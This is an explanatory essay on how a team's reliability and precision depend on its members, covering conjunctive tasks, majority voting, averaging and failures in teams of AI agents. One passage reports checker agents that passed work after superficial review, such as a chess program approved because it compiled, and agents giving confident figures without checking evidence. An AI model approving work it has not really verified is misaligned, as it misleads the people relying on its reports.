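# How the reliability and precision of a team depend on its members

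## What does it mean for a group to be reliable or precise?

The reliability of a group is the probability that the group gives the correct answer or completes its task without error. Researchers in several fields study how that probability depends on the members. Social psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s. Engineers study machines built from fallible parts, and political philosophers study juries and electorates. More recently, researchers have turned to teams of AI agents and to people who work with an AI system. Researchers in these fields don't always use "reliable", "precise" and "accurate" to mean the same thing.

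### Reliability

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary for engineers, defines *reliability* as the probability of performing as required over a period of time, under given conditions. For a person answering questions, we can leave out the period of time and define reliability as the share of questions of a certain kind that the person would get right in the long run.

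The words "as required" matter because reliability depends on how demanding the task is. In *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a RAND paper on why missiles failed so often, Carhart (1952) pointed out that a component becomes less reliable if engineers narrow the limits within which it must perform or lengthen the time for which it must run. Likewise, a bookkeeper who gets a total right to the nearest hundred pounds 99 times in 100 may get it right to the penny only 80 times. A reliability figure therefore describes a person doing a particular task, and comparing a group with its members makes sense only if both face the same task.

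Some recent work on AI uses "reliability" more broadly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. It treats accuracy, the share of tasks the agent gets right, separately. An agent that fails a task on every run gets the top score for consistent outcomes on that task, as does one that always succeeds, but its reliability in the narrower engineering sense is zero. Rabanser and colleagues use the broad sense when they report that 15 models had gained little reliability while their accuracy rose.

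### Precision and bias

Reliability suits questions with a right and a wrong answer. Many tasks instead require estimating a number, such as a cost or a date, and for these it is more useful to know how far off the estimates tend to be. Statistical precision measures how tightly the estimates cluster. It equals one divided by their variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Estimates of a weight with a standard deviation of 2 kg have a variance of 4 and a precision of 1/4, while a standard deviation of 8 kg gives a precision of 1/64.

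That definition does not mention the true value. ISO's international measurement standard, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), states that precision depends only on random errors and "does not relate to the true value". Bias is a separate quantity, the gap between the long-run mean of the estimates and the true value. ISO reserves "accuracy" for the combination of low bias and high precision.

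Suppose a crate weighs 100 kg. Ruth's estimates average 110 kg with a standard deviation of 2 kg, while Tom's average 100 kg with a standard deviation of 8 kg. Her variance is 4 and his is 64, so she is sixteen times as precise. But the average squared error of an estimate is the square of the bias plus the variance, which is 100 + 4 = 104 for Ruth and 0 + 64 = 64 for Tom. Tom's estimates are therefore better on this measure. Asking Ruth repeatedly and averaging her answers would not remove her bias, because the average would approach 110 kg.

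*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book, makes the same point with a shooting arcade. Each team of five friends shares one rifle, and every member fires one shot. Team B's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent gunsight. Someone looking at the back of the target, where no bull's-eye shows, could see that the shots are close together but not that they are off target. A committee that does not know the right answer is in the same position. It can measure how closely its members agree, but close agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the members share a common cause, a source like the rifle that makes them right or wrong together.

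Precision also has a non-numerical sense, which is the ability to draw fine distinctions in thought and language and keep them. A precise listener does not take an inspector's report that "we found no sign of a leak" to mean that there is no leak. A group's estimates can have no scatter and still be imprecise in this sense. Three managers may all say that a project will take six weeks, while one means six weeks of work and another means six weeks on the calendar.

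### The weakest, the average and the best member

A group's score alone does not show whether forming the group was worthwhile. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, give a hypothetical example in which individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg. Hardly anyone would call a gain of 5 kg from three more people a success.

The natural way to assess a group's judgment is to compare it with that of its members. Doing better than the weakest member matters where a single bad performance could ruin the result. A second comparison is with the average member, whose reliability is what an employer would get by picking one person from the group at random. The best-member standard requires the group to at least equal its best member working alone. Team researchers call it strong synergy when a group outperforms even its best member.

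Whether groups appear to outperform individuals can depend on whether they are compared with a randomly chosen individual or the best one. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 laboratory tasks, alone or in groups of three or six, with each task at three levels of difficulty. The researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had worked separately. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the experimental conditions, but they beat the best individual in only 5 tasks and 26% of conditions.

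The best-member standard is hard to meet, for two reasons. The top scorer on a given day is partly lucky, so the best score among six people will usually be somewhat higher than the ablest of them would get on average. Also, the experimenters knew who had scored highest only because they had already marked the work. An employer who cannot tell in advance which of six candidates is best cannot count on picking that person, so for that employer the average is the fairer comparison.

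Results also varied widely by task. Depending on the conditions, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual. They beat the best individual at constructing words, for example, but had no advantage over individuals in a game of Whac-a-Mole.

### Steiner's task types and the combiner

In 1972 the social psychologist Ivan Steiner gave an influential account of why the task matters so much, classifying group tasks partly by how the members' performance turns into the group's.

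A conjunctive task succeeds only if every member's part succeeds. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck give the example of climbers roped together, who move at the pace of the slowest and reach the summit only if all of them get past a difficult overhang. Extra members tend to lower performance, since a larger party is more likely to include a very weak climber. The weakest climber limits the party less if the members can divide the work, for instance by sending the strongest ahead to fix ropes and help the others over.

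A group succeeds at a disjunctive task if one member solves it and the others recognise the solution. For example, when three friends are stuck on a crossword clue, one says the word and the others see at once that it fits. Psychologists call this instant recognition a eureka effect. According to Jorgensen's dissertation *Group size* (1973), if a proportion q of people cannot solve the problem alone, a group of n people drawn at random contains at least one solver with probability 1 − qⁿ. When half of all people can solve it, this probability is 0.75 for two people and 0.875 for three, but a twenty-first member raises it by less than one in a million.

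In a pooled task the members all answer the same question, and the group votes on their answers or averages them. Friends who each guess how long a drive will take, and then plan on the mean, are doing a pooled task. Steiner's closest category is the compensatory task, in which, according to the teaching notes in University of Oregon's *Task performance*, the group should do better than most of its members because averaging reduces errors. Voting sits nearer to his discretionary tasks, where the group decides for itself how to put its members' contributions together. (His scheme also includes additive tasks such as pulling a weight, where individual outputs simply sum.)

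Every group needs a combiner to turn its members' outputs into one answer. The combiner may be a rule for counting votes, a person in charge or a computer program. In an early engineering example, Carhart calculated that a missile with two guidance systems, each 75% reliable, would have working guidance about 94% of the time, because both would fail together only once in sixteen flights. This was on the condition that the "switching or decision device" between them was also reliable. If neither system could steer without that device, and the device worked only 80% of the time, the missile's guidance would be 0.8 × 0.9375 = 75% reliable, the same as with one system and no device.

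People can also fail when they combine members' answers into a group decision. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 study in which Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. Crews failed to adopt the correct solution in one case out of ten when the pilot had found it before the discussion, but in a third of cases when the gunner, who had the lowest rank, had found it.

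Steiner (1966), in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity*, complained that researchers often confused what groups accomplish with what they can accomplish. To separate the two, he proposed that actual productivity equals potential productivity minus the losses due to faulty process. The task and the members' abilities determine the potential, and the losses come from poor coordination or reduced effort. Jorgensen tested the idea with groups of up to seven people answering multiple-choice questions. Scores rose with group size, as he had predicted, but the losses stayed roughly constant, though he had expected them to grow.

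### One team, three results

Three people, A, B and C, are right with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. They are independent, so whether one of them is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Their average probability of being right is about 0.767.

If the task is conjunctive, the probabilities multiply: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, give this as the product law for systems that work only if all their components work. The team does worse than C alone, because A and B sometimes fail when C succeeds. When each member has a chance of failing, the weakest member sets only an upper limit on the team's reliability, and every further member lowers it. The saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link therefore overstates the team's reliability here, although it holds for the speed of a roped party.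 Carhart calculated that a missile with 50 components, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time.

If the three members vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right when all three are right (0.432), when only C is wrong (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288), when only B is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108) or when only A is wrong (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048). The sum is 0.876, well above the members' average reliability but slightly below A's. The vote does worse than A because C decides the outcome when A and B disagree. In those cases A is right 69% of the time and C only 60%, so the team would do better to follow A. If C's reliability rose above 0.69, the vote would be more reliable than A alone.

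If one recognised success is enough, the team fails only when all three members fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.008. Its reliability is therefore 0.992, higher than any member's. This assumes that the team always recognises a correct answer when a member has one. To match A working alone, it would need to adopt the correct answer in about 91% of those cases. Torrance's crews fell slightly short of that rate when the pilot was right, and far short when the gunner was.

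| What the task requires | Members who must be right | Reliability of the team | Compared with its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part succeeds | 3 of 3 | 0.432 | below the weakest (0.6) |
| A majority is right | at least 2 of 3 | 0.876 | between the average (0.767) and the best (0.9) |
| One recognised success | at least 1 of 3 | 0.992 | above the best |

Engineers treat all three as versions of one model, the "k out of n" system, which works if at least k of its n components work. In the operations research textbook from McGraw-Hill (2021), a system that needs every part is the case k = n, and a system that needs only one part is the case k = 1. The rows of the table describe the same people and differ only in k.

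Two general claims about groups correspond to opposite ends of that table. One is that a team can be only a little more precise than its least precise member, because careless partners undo careful work. The other goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in 1785 that a majority of independent judges, each more often right than wrong, becomes more reliable as more judges join. The general form of this idea is that larger bodies make better decisions than smaller ones or single individuals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the increasing-reliability hypothesis. Neither claim can hold for every task, as A, B and C show, so the question is when the weakest member sets the limit and when adding members improves the group's judgment.

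## When is a team held down by its weakest member?

The claim that a team can be only a little more precise than its least precise member comes from Abram Demski's *Power vs Precision*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He is mainly interested in precision of thought and language, but he argues from a physical analogy.

### Demski's argument

Physical power is the amount of force a person can exert. More power lets a person arrange matter in more ways, while precision lets them select one particular arrangement. A bodybuilder is more than strong enough to weave a basket but may lack the control. Power roughly adds up across a team, so several people can move a boulder that none of them could move alone.

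Precision does not add up in this way. Demski imagines a society that cares about building beautiful piles of rocks. Someone with steady hands can balance a rock precisely, but a clumsy partner will probably knock it over. The steady partner learns to stop balancing rocks so finely, or uses that skill to build piles that will survive the clumsy partner's handling.

The clumsy partner in this story holds the team down through damage, by ruining good work, and through adaptation, because the precise partner expects damage and stops attempting fragile work. Suppose a delicate pile is worth 10 points and a squat one 6, and the clumsy partner topples 60% of delicate piles but only 10% of squat ones. A delicate pile then earns 4 points on average and a squat one 5.4, so the precise partner should build squat piles. Most of the team's loss comes from the delicate piles that nobody attempts, so an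 outsider who counted only the few accidents would think the clumsy partner did little harm. If the clumsy partner toppled only 30% of delicate piles, these would earn 7 points on average and would be the better choice.

Demski thinks roughly the same thing happens in conversation. His example is the sentence "wearing sunscreen is correlated with skin cancer". This could be true because people who sunbathe a lot use more sunscreen, but many listeners will hear it as advice not to wear any. In a group where enough people make that mistake, the careful sentence does harm. Precise speakers therefore learn to "fuzz out" their language, and the effort they put into avoiding misreadings can't go into anything else. Demski reckons that when the audience is large and diverse enough, a speaker can get about five words across.

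Specialised fields partly escape this problem. Another LessWrong writer, Vaniver, suggested that specialists can speak with precision because they are free to invent exact vocabulary. Demski adds that a specialised field also filters its members. Everyone in a chemistry lab knows how to avoid contamination and poisoning, so chemists can set up fragile arrangements of chemicals and tools that would not last in a public food court. He also expects looser kinds of thinking, such as grouping similar things together, to benefit from large numbers of people, as moving a boulder does, though he is not sure of this.

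Teaching, like filtering, may raise the precision of a group's weakest members. A commenter on the post compared mental power to computer hardware and mental precision to software. If good methods can spread from person to person as software does, the most precise members can teach the others, and precision should limit groups less than Demski's argument implies. Teaching seems more likely to work for telling correlation from causation, which a person can learn in an afternoon, than for keeping one's hands steady.

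Demski offers no measurements and acknowledges that he uses "precision" to mean several things. His argument is easiest to check when precision means doing one's own part without error and the task is conjunctive, meaning that every part must succeed.

### What the mathematics of conjunctive tasks implies

If the three members of a team succeed at their parts independently, with probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.9, the product law gives the team a reliability of 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 ≈ 0.882, which is lower than its weakest member's 0.9.

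Independence is often a doubtful assumption, but some conclusions hold without it. Whenever the whole team succeeds, the weakest member has succeeded too, so the team cannot succeed more often than that member does. There is also a lower limit. The team fails only if at least one member fails, so its probability of failure is at most the sum of the members' probabilities of failure. If the members' reliabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the team's reliability R must satisfy

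1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ R ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₙ.

For the team of three, these limits are 0.88 and 0.90. Reliability reaches 0.90 if the strong members fail only when the weak one does, as they might if a power cut stopped everyone at once. It drops to 0.88 if no two members ever fail on the same occasion. Dependence therefore makes little difference to a small team of reliable members, but it can matter a great deal in a long chain. With 50 parts, each 99% reliable, the limits are 0.50 and 0.99.

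For a fixed task, multiplying the members' reliabilities puts the team at or below its weakest member, not slightly above as Demski claims. A team can rise above that level if its members correct one another. Suppose the two strong members correct half of the weak member's mistakes, raising the reliability of the weak member's part from 90% to 95%. The team's reliability is then 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.931. The team can also choose an easier task. Carhart observed that a component becomes less reliable when engineers narrow its permitted limits. Widening the limits makes it more reliable, and Demski's rock-stackers use this when they settle for squat piles.

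The next table compares some ways of improving the team, assuming independence and no correction.

| Change | Members' reliabilities | Team's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99, 0.99, 0.9 | 0.882 |
| Remove nine-tenths of the weakest member's errors | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.970 |
| Remove nine-tenths of one strong member's errors | 0.999, 0.99, 0.9 | 0.890 |
| Make both strong members perfect | 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.900 |

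Helping the weakest member improves the team's reliability far more than making both of the others perfect, mostly because the weakest member has more errors to remove. An extra percentage point of reliability in a strong member adds 0.89 points to the team's reliability, almost as much as the 0.98 points from the same gain in the weak one, but a strong member has only one point left to gain.

When errors are rare, the team's failure rate is close to the sum of its members' failure rates. The weakest member holds the team down when that member's errors make up most of the total, as they do here (0.10 out of 0.12). In a long chain, the other members' errors can add up to more than the weakest member's. If one member is 90% reliable and thirty others are 99% reliable, the team succeeds 67% of the time. Raising the weakest member to 99% increases this to 73%, while raising the other thirty to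 99.9% increases it to 87%.

### The O-ring theory

Multiplication also affects who should work with whom. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds an economic model on multiplication. The model is named after the part, one of thousands, that malfunctioned in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode.

In the model, a firm's product requires n tasks. A worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Mistakes are independent. If we leave out capital, the firm's expected output is

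q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB,

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. A firm cannot make up for low skill with numbers. Two mediocre chefs, for example, do not replace one good one.

The number of tasks n need not equal the number of workers. Kremer notes that a waiter's job could count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks (ordering, serving and payment), each with a q of about 0.99. The product of the q values shrinks when more things can go wrong, not simply because a job is split among more people.

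Kremer's main result is that skilled workers end up in the same firms. Suppose there are two firms with two tasks each, and four workers with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. If each firm hires one worker of each kind, both get 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the full value, for a total of 1.08. If one firm hires both skilled workers, it gets 0.81 and the other gets 0.36, for a total of 1.17. Competition leads to the second arrangement. A firm that already has a skilled worker gains 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.27 by hiring a second skilled worker instead of an unskilled one. A firm with an unskilled worker gains only 0.18 from the same choice, so the first firm can offer a higher wage. The same reasoning applies whenever better colleagues make a worker's own skill more valuable.

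Small differences in skill lead to large differences in output. With ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 90% of the product's value, while workers with a q of 0.95 preserve 60%. The first group is about 4% more skilled but produces 51% more value.

Kremer's model also gives an economic reason for something like Demski's adaptation. If workers in two of the tasks, say accounting and machine maintenance, become half as good, output falls by 75%. The reward for extra skill in every other task also falls by 75%, so people in those jobs have less reason to train. When employers cannot observe skill accurately, they match workers less well, and the value of a person's education depends on how much education everyone else gets. Two similar populations could therefore settle at different levels of skill. Teaching may not remove the limit, because people have less reason to learn careful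 methods if their colleagues are careless.

As evidence, Kremer notes that secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and that rich countries specialise in complicated products such as aircraft. The model would explain both patterns, but he accepts that each may have several causes, so they are weak evidence that multiplication is responsible.

If one worker can back up another, the prediction reverses, and it is better to pair the strongest workers with the weakest. Kremer gives the example of two people assigned to fly an aeroplane, where one takes over if the other fails. With the same four workers, and a flight that fails only if both of its pilots fail, pairing equally reliable workers gives success rates of 99% and 84%, or an average of 1.83 successful flights out of two. Mixed pairs each succeed 96% of the time, which raises the average to 1.92.

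Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can spot a defective item and avoid wasting more work on it. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more valuable work. Inspection in this version of the model saves labour but does not repair defects, so the share of items that survive every stage is still the workers' skills multiplied together.

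### Findings lost between AI agents

Teams of AI agents leave records of their messages, so researchers can trace where work goes wrong. The agents usually run on a large language model, a system that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Some critics have applied the product rule to language models themselves. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a passage of 100 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects that this treats all tokens as equally risky. It cites research in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended much on distant context. If nine of the 100 tokens carried the 1% risk and the others carried none, the passage would be entirely right 91% of the time. The paper draws on other people's findings and does not measure the error rates directly, but it is a useful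 warning for anyone who multiplies error rates along a chain of agents, where some steps matter much more than others.

Handing over information is one step that can matter. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) modelled a common arrangement in which agents at the bottom of a tree discover N findings, such as facts or test results. Each agent above them receives b items, summarises them and passes the summary up, until the agent at the top writes the final answer. An item survives a summary with probability Cb^(−δ), where C is the probability that an agent passes on an item when it receives only that item, and δ measures how quickly the probability falls as the agent receives more items.

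If one agent handles everything, b equals N, and the expected number of findings in the final answer is N × CN^(−δ) = CN^(1−δ). Rong He calls this number the yield. In a tree with k levels, each agent handles only b = N^(1/k) items, but a finding has to survive k summaries. The yield is then N × (Cb^(−δ))^k. Since b^k = N, this simplifies to

C^k N^(1−δ).

Adding levels gives each agent a shorter list but passes each finding through more agents, and these two effects cancel exactly. Each extra level still multiplies the number of findings that survive by C. Rong He estimated C at 0.571 and δ at 0.34. With those values, about 12 of 100 findings would reach the final answer through a single agent, and about 7 through a tree with two levels.

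The estimates come from records of 600 tasks done by a research agent that searches the web. The estimate of δ is based on whether the agent ever used each of the 98,768 web addresses its searches returned. Doubling the number of addresses already in front of the agent cut a new address's chance of use by about a fifth. The estimate of C is based on 550 searches that returned exactly one result. The agent's next message mentioned that result, by its address or distinctive words from its title, 57.1% of the time.

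This is only an indirect measure of how well one agent summarises another's report. An agent that rightly ignores a useless search result is counted as having lost a finding, so the true C may be higher. The model also assumes that C is the same at every level and that each item is kept or lost independently of the others. All the research records come from one design of agent. The algebra gives a good reason to expect extra levels to lose information, but 0.571 is only a rough guide to how much.

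A second level can still be worthwhile for other reasons. The top agent reads fewer items, so fewer errors can enter the one record that lasts for the whole task. Delegation can also save money. Rong He calculates that two levels deliver more findings than one agent for the same money once the task involves more than about 400 findings.

All the agents in this model are equally good, so the loss comes from the number of handovers rather than from a weak member. Agents higher in the tree cannot restore the lost findings because they never receive them. Rong He points out that agents in such a tree work on different subtasks, so none has a copy of another's work.

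### Errors passed between AI agents

A later agent can notice a false statement, unlike a missing one. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often false statements spoil a team's answer. They gave teams questions that require combining facts from several documents, and altered a name, date, quantity or relation in the material. They showed the false version either to every agent that read the shared material or to only one agent. They used three Qwen models and six ways of organising the team, including a simple sequence, voting, debate and a loop with feedback.

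When the error was in the shared material, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers added errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by an average of about 2 to 4 points. One misinformed member did not reduce these teams' accuracy to its own, probably because the other agents still had the correct information and could outweigh or correct the false version. When the error was shared, no agent had a correct version to check it against. The averages cover all six arrangements, so they are not evidence that a simple sequence is as resilient as a vote.

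The loss of accuracy also depended on how the team was organised. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh of agents when the error was shared, but only from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

Yu and colleagues also built a model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), to predict how far an error will spread. They run the same question with and without the error and measure how much the error or the messages from earlier agents change what each agent reads, and how much that change alters what it writes. REPA then combines these measurements along the routes that messages take. In a simplified chain where three agents each multiply the distortion they receive by a factor of one half, an eighth of it would reach the end. An agent that amplified errors would have a factor above 1. If several routes lead to the final answer, REPA adds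 their contributions.

REPA predicted which situations would distort the final output most, with a rank correlation of about 0.84 for each of the three models (1 would be a perfect ordering). A direct statistical fit from the initial error to the final output, which left out the steps in between, averaged 0.47. Yu and colleagues also assembled ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions from ten subject areas and question sets. REPA's average correlation there was 0.81, but in some areas its estimates of the size of the effect were off even though it ranked the situations well.

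These figures measure how much the content of the final output changes, not how likely it is to be wrong. Another AI model did the scoring. In the original prediction tests, the researchers told it which error they had inserted and instructed it not to treat this as evidence, but knowing the error could still have influenced its scores. The experiments also don't show whether the results extend beyond Qwen models and fixed workflows.

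Yu and colleagues also replaced the instructions of one or two agents so that they did no useful work. Accuracy was about 17%, compared with 32% for intact teams, and restoring a single agent, chosen with REPA's help, brought it back to about 31%. This is close to what the product rule would suggest for a team in which one part has failed. An agent that contributed nothing could therefore do far more harm than one that had read a false fact. REPA helped by locating the fault, which is hard because a failed agent makes the agents after it look bad as well.

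### Handovers and checks that fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST-Data, the largest collection of failures in teams of AI agents, drawn from 1,642 runs of seven systems. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the much stronger models of late 2026 would fail, but the kinds of failure are more informative.

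Human experts studied about 150 runs and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure, called MAST. An AI model then labelled the whole collection, agreeing with the experts on 94% of labels in a test. About 44% of the labelled failures concerned the design of the system, such as agents that repeated steps or did not recognise that they had finished. About 32% arose between agents, and 24% involved stopping too early or checking badly. One run can contain several failures. Rong He, who reanalysed the same data, found at least one failure between agents in 53% of runs.

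In one example, an agent operating a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it to its supervising agent, which did not request it, and the login failed repeatedly. Either agent could have prevented this problem, which lay in the communication between them. All the agents in each set of runs used the same underlying model, so differences in basic ability are unlikely to explain such failures. Rong He estimates from these records that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another goes off target, though the estimate rests almost entirely on data from one of the seven systems.

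Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not remove these failures, and they compare the systems to badly organised companies with capable staff. They changed the design of ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, while keeping the same model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4%, and adding a step that checked the program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. These gains show that organisation matters, but many tasks still failed, so it remains unclear how much a better model would have helped.

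The list may also not fit every kind of team. The systems in MAST-Data share a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private records. Some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise in the same form there. New failures also appear, such as when an agent has a useful capability that the others never discover.

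Many of the systems in MAST-Data included an agent whose job was to check the work, so in principle they could have caught errors from earlier steps. Systems with explicit checkers generally had fewer failures, but the checks were often superficial. ChatDev produced a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar lapse in a sequence of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

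How much a checker helps depends on the share of errors it catches. A chain of ten independent steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds 60% of the time. A checker that caught and repaired one error in five at every step would raise this to 66%, and one that caught four in five would raise it to 90%, provided neither spoiled any correct work. Engineers can also have several agents repeat each step and vote on the result, but voting works only if the agents do not all make the same mistake.

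## When does voting or averaging make a group better than its members?

Each extra member adds another chance of failure in a conjunctive task, whereas in a pooled task members who are right can outvote or offset those who are wrong. The gain from pooling is easiest to calculate when members err independently and are weighted equally.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 concerns a majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version assumes that all voters have the same probability p > 1/2 of being right, and that they are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1.

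The probability that exactly k of n members are right is C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The majority is right if k is more than half of n, so its reliability is

P = the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

With three members who are each right 60% of the time, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. Larger groups do much better:

| Members | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 55% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
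|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

To see why reliability rises, suppose two voters join a group of 2m + 1. They can change the result only if the existing vote is as close as possible and both of them vote for the losing side. If the correct answer is behind by one vote, two correct newcomers rescue it. If it is ahead by one, two mistaken newcomers defeat it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the difference between these two probabilities as

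C(2m + 1, m + 1) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ⁺¹ × (2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above 1/2, so the newcomers help more often than they harm. For a single member with p = 0.6, the gain is 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, which raises reliability from 0.6 to 0.648.

Reliability approaches 1 because of the law of large numbers. Among n voters, the share of correct votes averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points for 11 voters, so the share often falls below half. For 101 voters it is about 5 points, so a wrong majority requires a share about two standard deviations below the mean.

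These figures describe a group's record over many votes. The chance that a particular majority is right depends on its margin. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if each member is right with probability p, a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ). Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict about 94% of the time overall, but only 84% of the time when they split 8 to 6. For a given margin, the size of the group makes no difference. If 101 people who are each right 60% of the time split 51 to 50, the majority is right with probability 0.6, the same as for any one of them.

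Real groups seldom gain as much from voting as the theorem implies. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three AI classifiers to identify speakers at city council meetings. The classifiers were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best classifier. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All three ran on the same underlying model, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

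### Voters who are usually wrong, or unequal

If p is below 1/2, the factor 2p − 1 is negative, and each added pair of members makes the majority less likely to be right. Among 101 people who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 2% of the time. A group that knew it was this unreliable could reverse its verdict, but people rarely know which questions they tend to get wrong.

Adding voters can make a group less accurate even when each voter is right more often than not overall, because a voter's chance of being right can differ from question to question. In one of Liu's examples, voters have an 80% chance of being right on three-fifths of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest. One voter is right 60% of the time overall and a majority of five is right 63% of the time, but a very large majority falls back to 60% because it gets every question of the first kind right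 and every question of the second kind wrong. Liu cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 voted repeatedly on physics questions, and its accuracy rose and then fell as votes were added.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar problem. An AI model judged up to nine times whether a piece of work met each of a list of criteria. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the criteria, though it judged most of the others correctly. On that fifth, a single vote was correct 10.5% of the time, a majority of five 4.4% of the time, and a majority of nine never. The zero was inevitable because the same nine judgments were used to identify these criteria, so the size of the group is the more useful finding.

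Unequal ability causes a different problem, because weaker members can outvote an expert. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The expert would need to be joined by 32 such people in total before the majority was as reliable as the expert alone. The group could avoid this loss by giving the expert more votes, provided it knew who the expert was.

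If each new member is weaker than the last, the majority can become steadily less reliable and end up no better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two conditions that prevent this. If the members' average reliability stays above 1/2 by some fixed amount, the majority in a large enough group is still almost certain to be right, although adding a particular member may make it less reliable. If each group is a random sample from a fixed population of voters who are all better than a coin toss, larger groups are more reliable on average.

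With more than two possible answers, members don't need to be right even half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* (2020) explains that each voter only needs to be more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If 40% of people tend to choose the right answer out of three and 30% choose each of the others, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes in a large group.

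### Averaging numerical estimates

For numerical estimates, the usual counterpart of a vote is the mean. Suppose each of n people makes an independent estimate with variance σ². The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the total of the estimates has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n divides its variance by n², and the variance of the mean is therefore

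nσ²/n² = σ²/n.

Since precision is one divided by variance, the mean of n estimates is n times as precise as one estimate. The standard deviation falls only by a factor of √n, so halving it takes four times as many people.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the members share. If each person's estimates are too high by b on average, so is the group's mean, and its expected squared error is b² + σ²/n. Tom's estimates of a 100 kg crate were unbiased with a variance of 64, so the average of sixteen people like him has a variance of 4. This is as precise as a single estimate from Ruth, without her bias. Ruth's estimates were 10 kg too high on average, with an expected squared error of 104. Averaging sixteen people like her reduces this only to 100.25.

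Equal averaging can also make a group less precise than its best member when members differ in precision. If two people make independent, unbiased estimates with variances v and w, their average has a variance of (v + w)/4. If v is the smaller variance, the average is more precise than the better estimate only when w is less than 3v. The less precise member therefore limits the group less strictly than the weakest member does in a conjunctive task.

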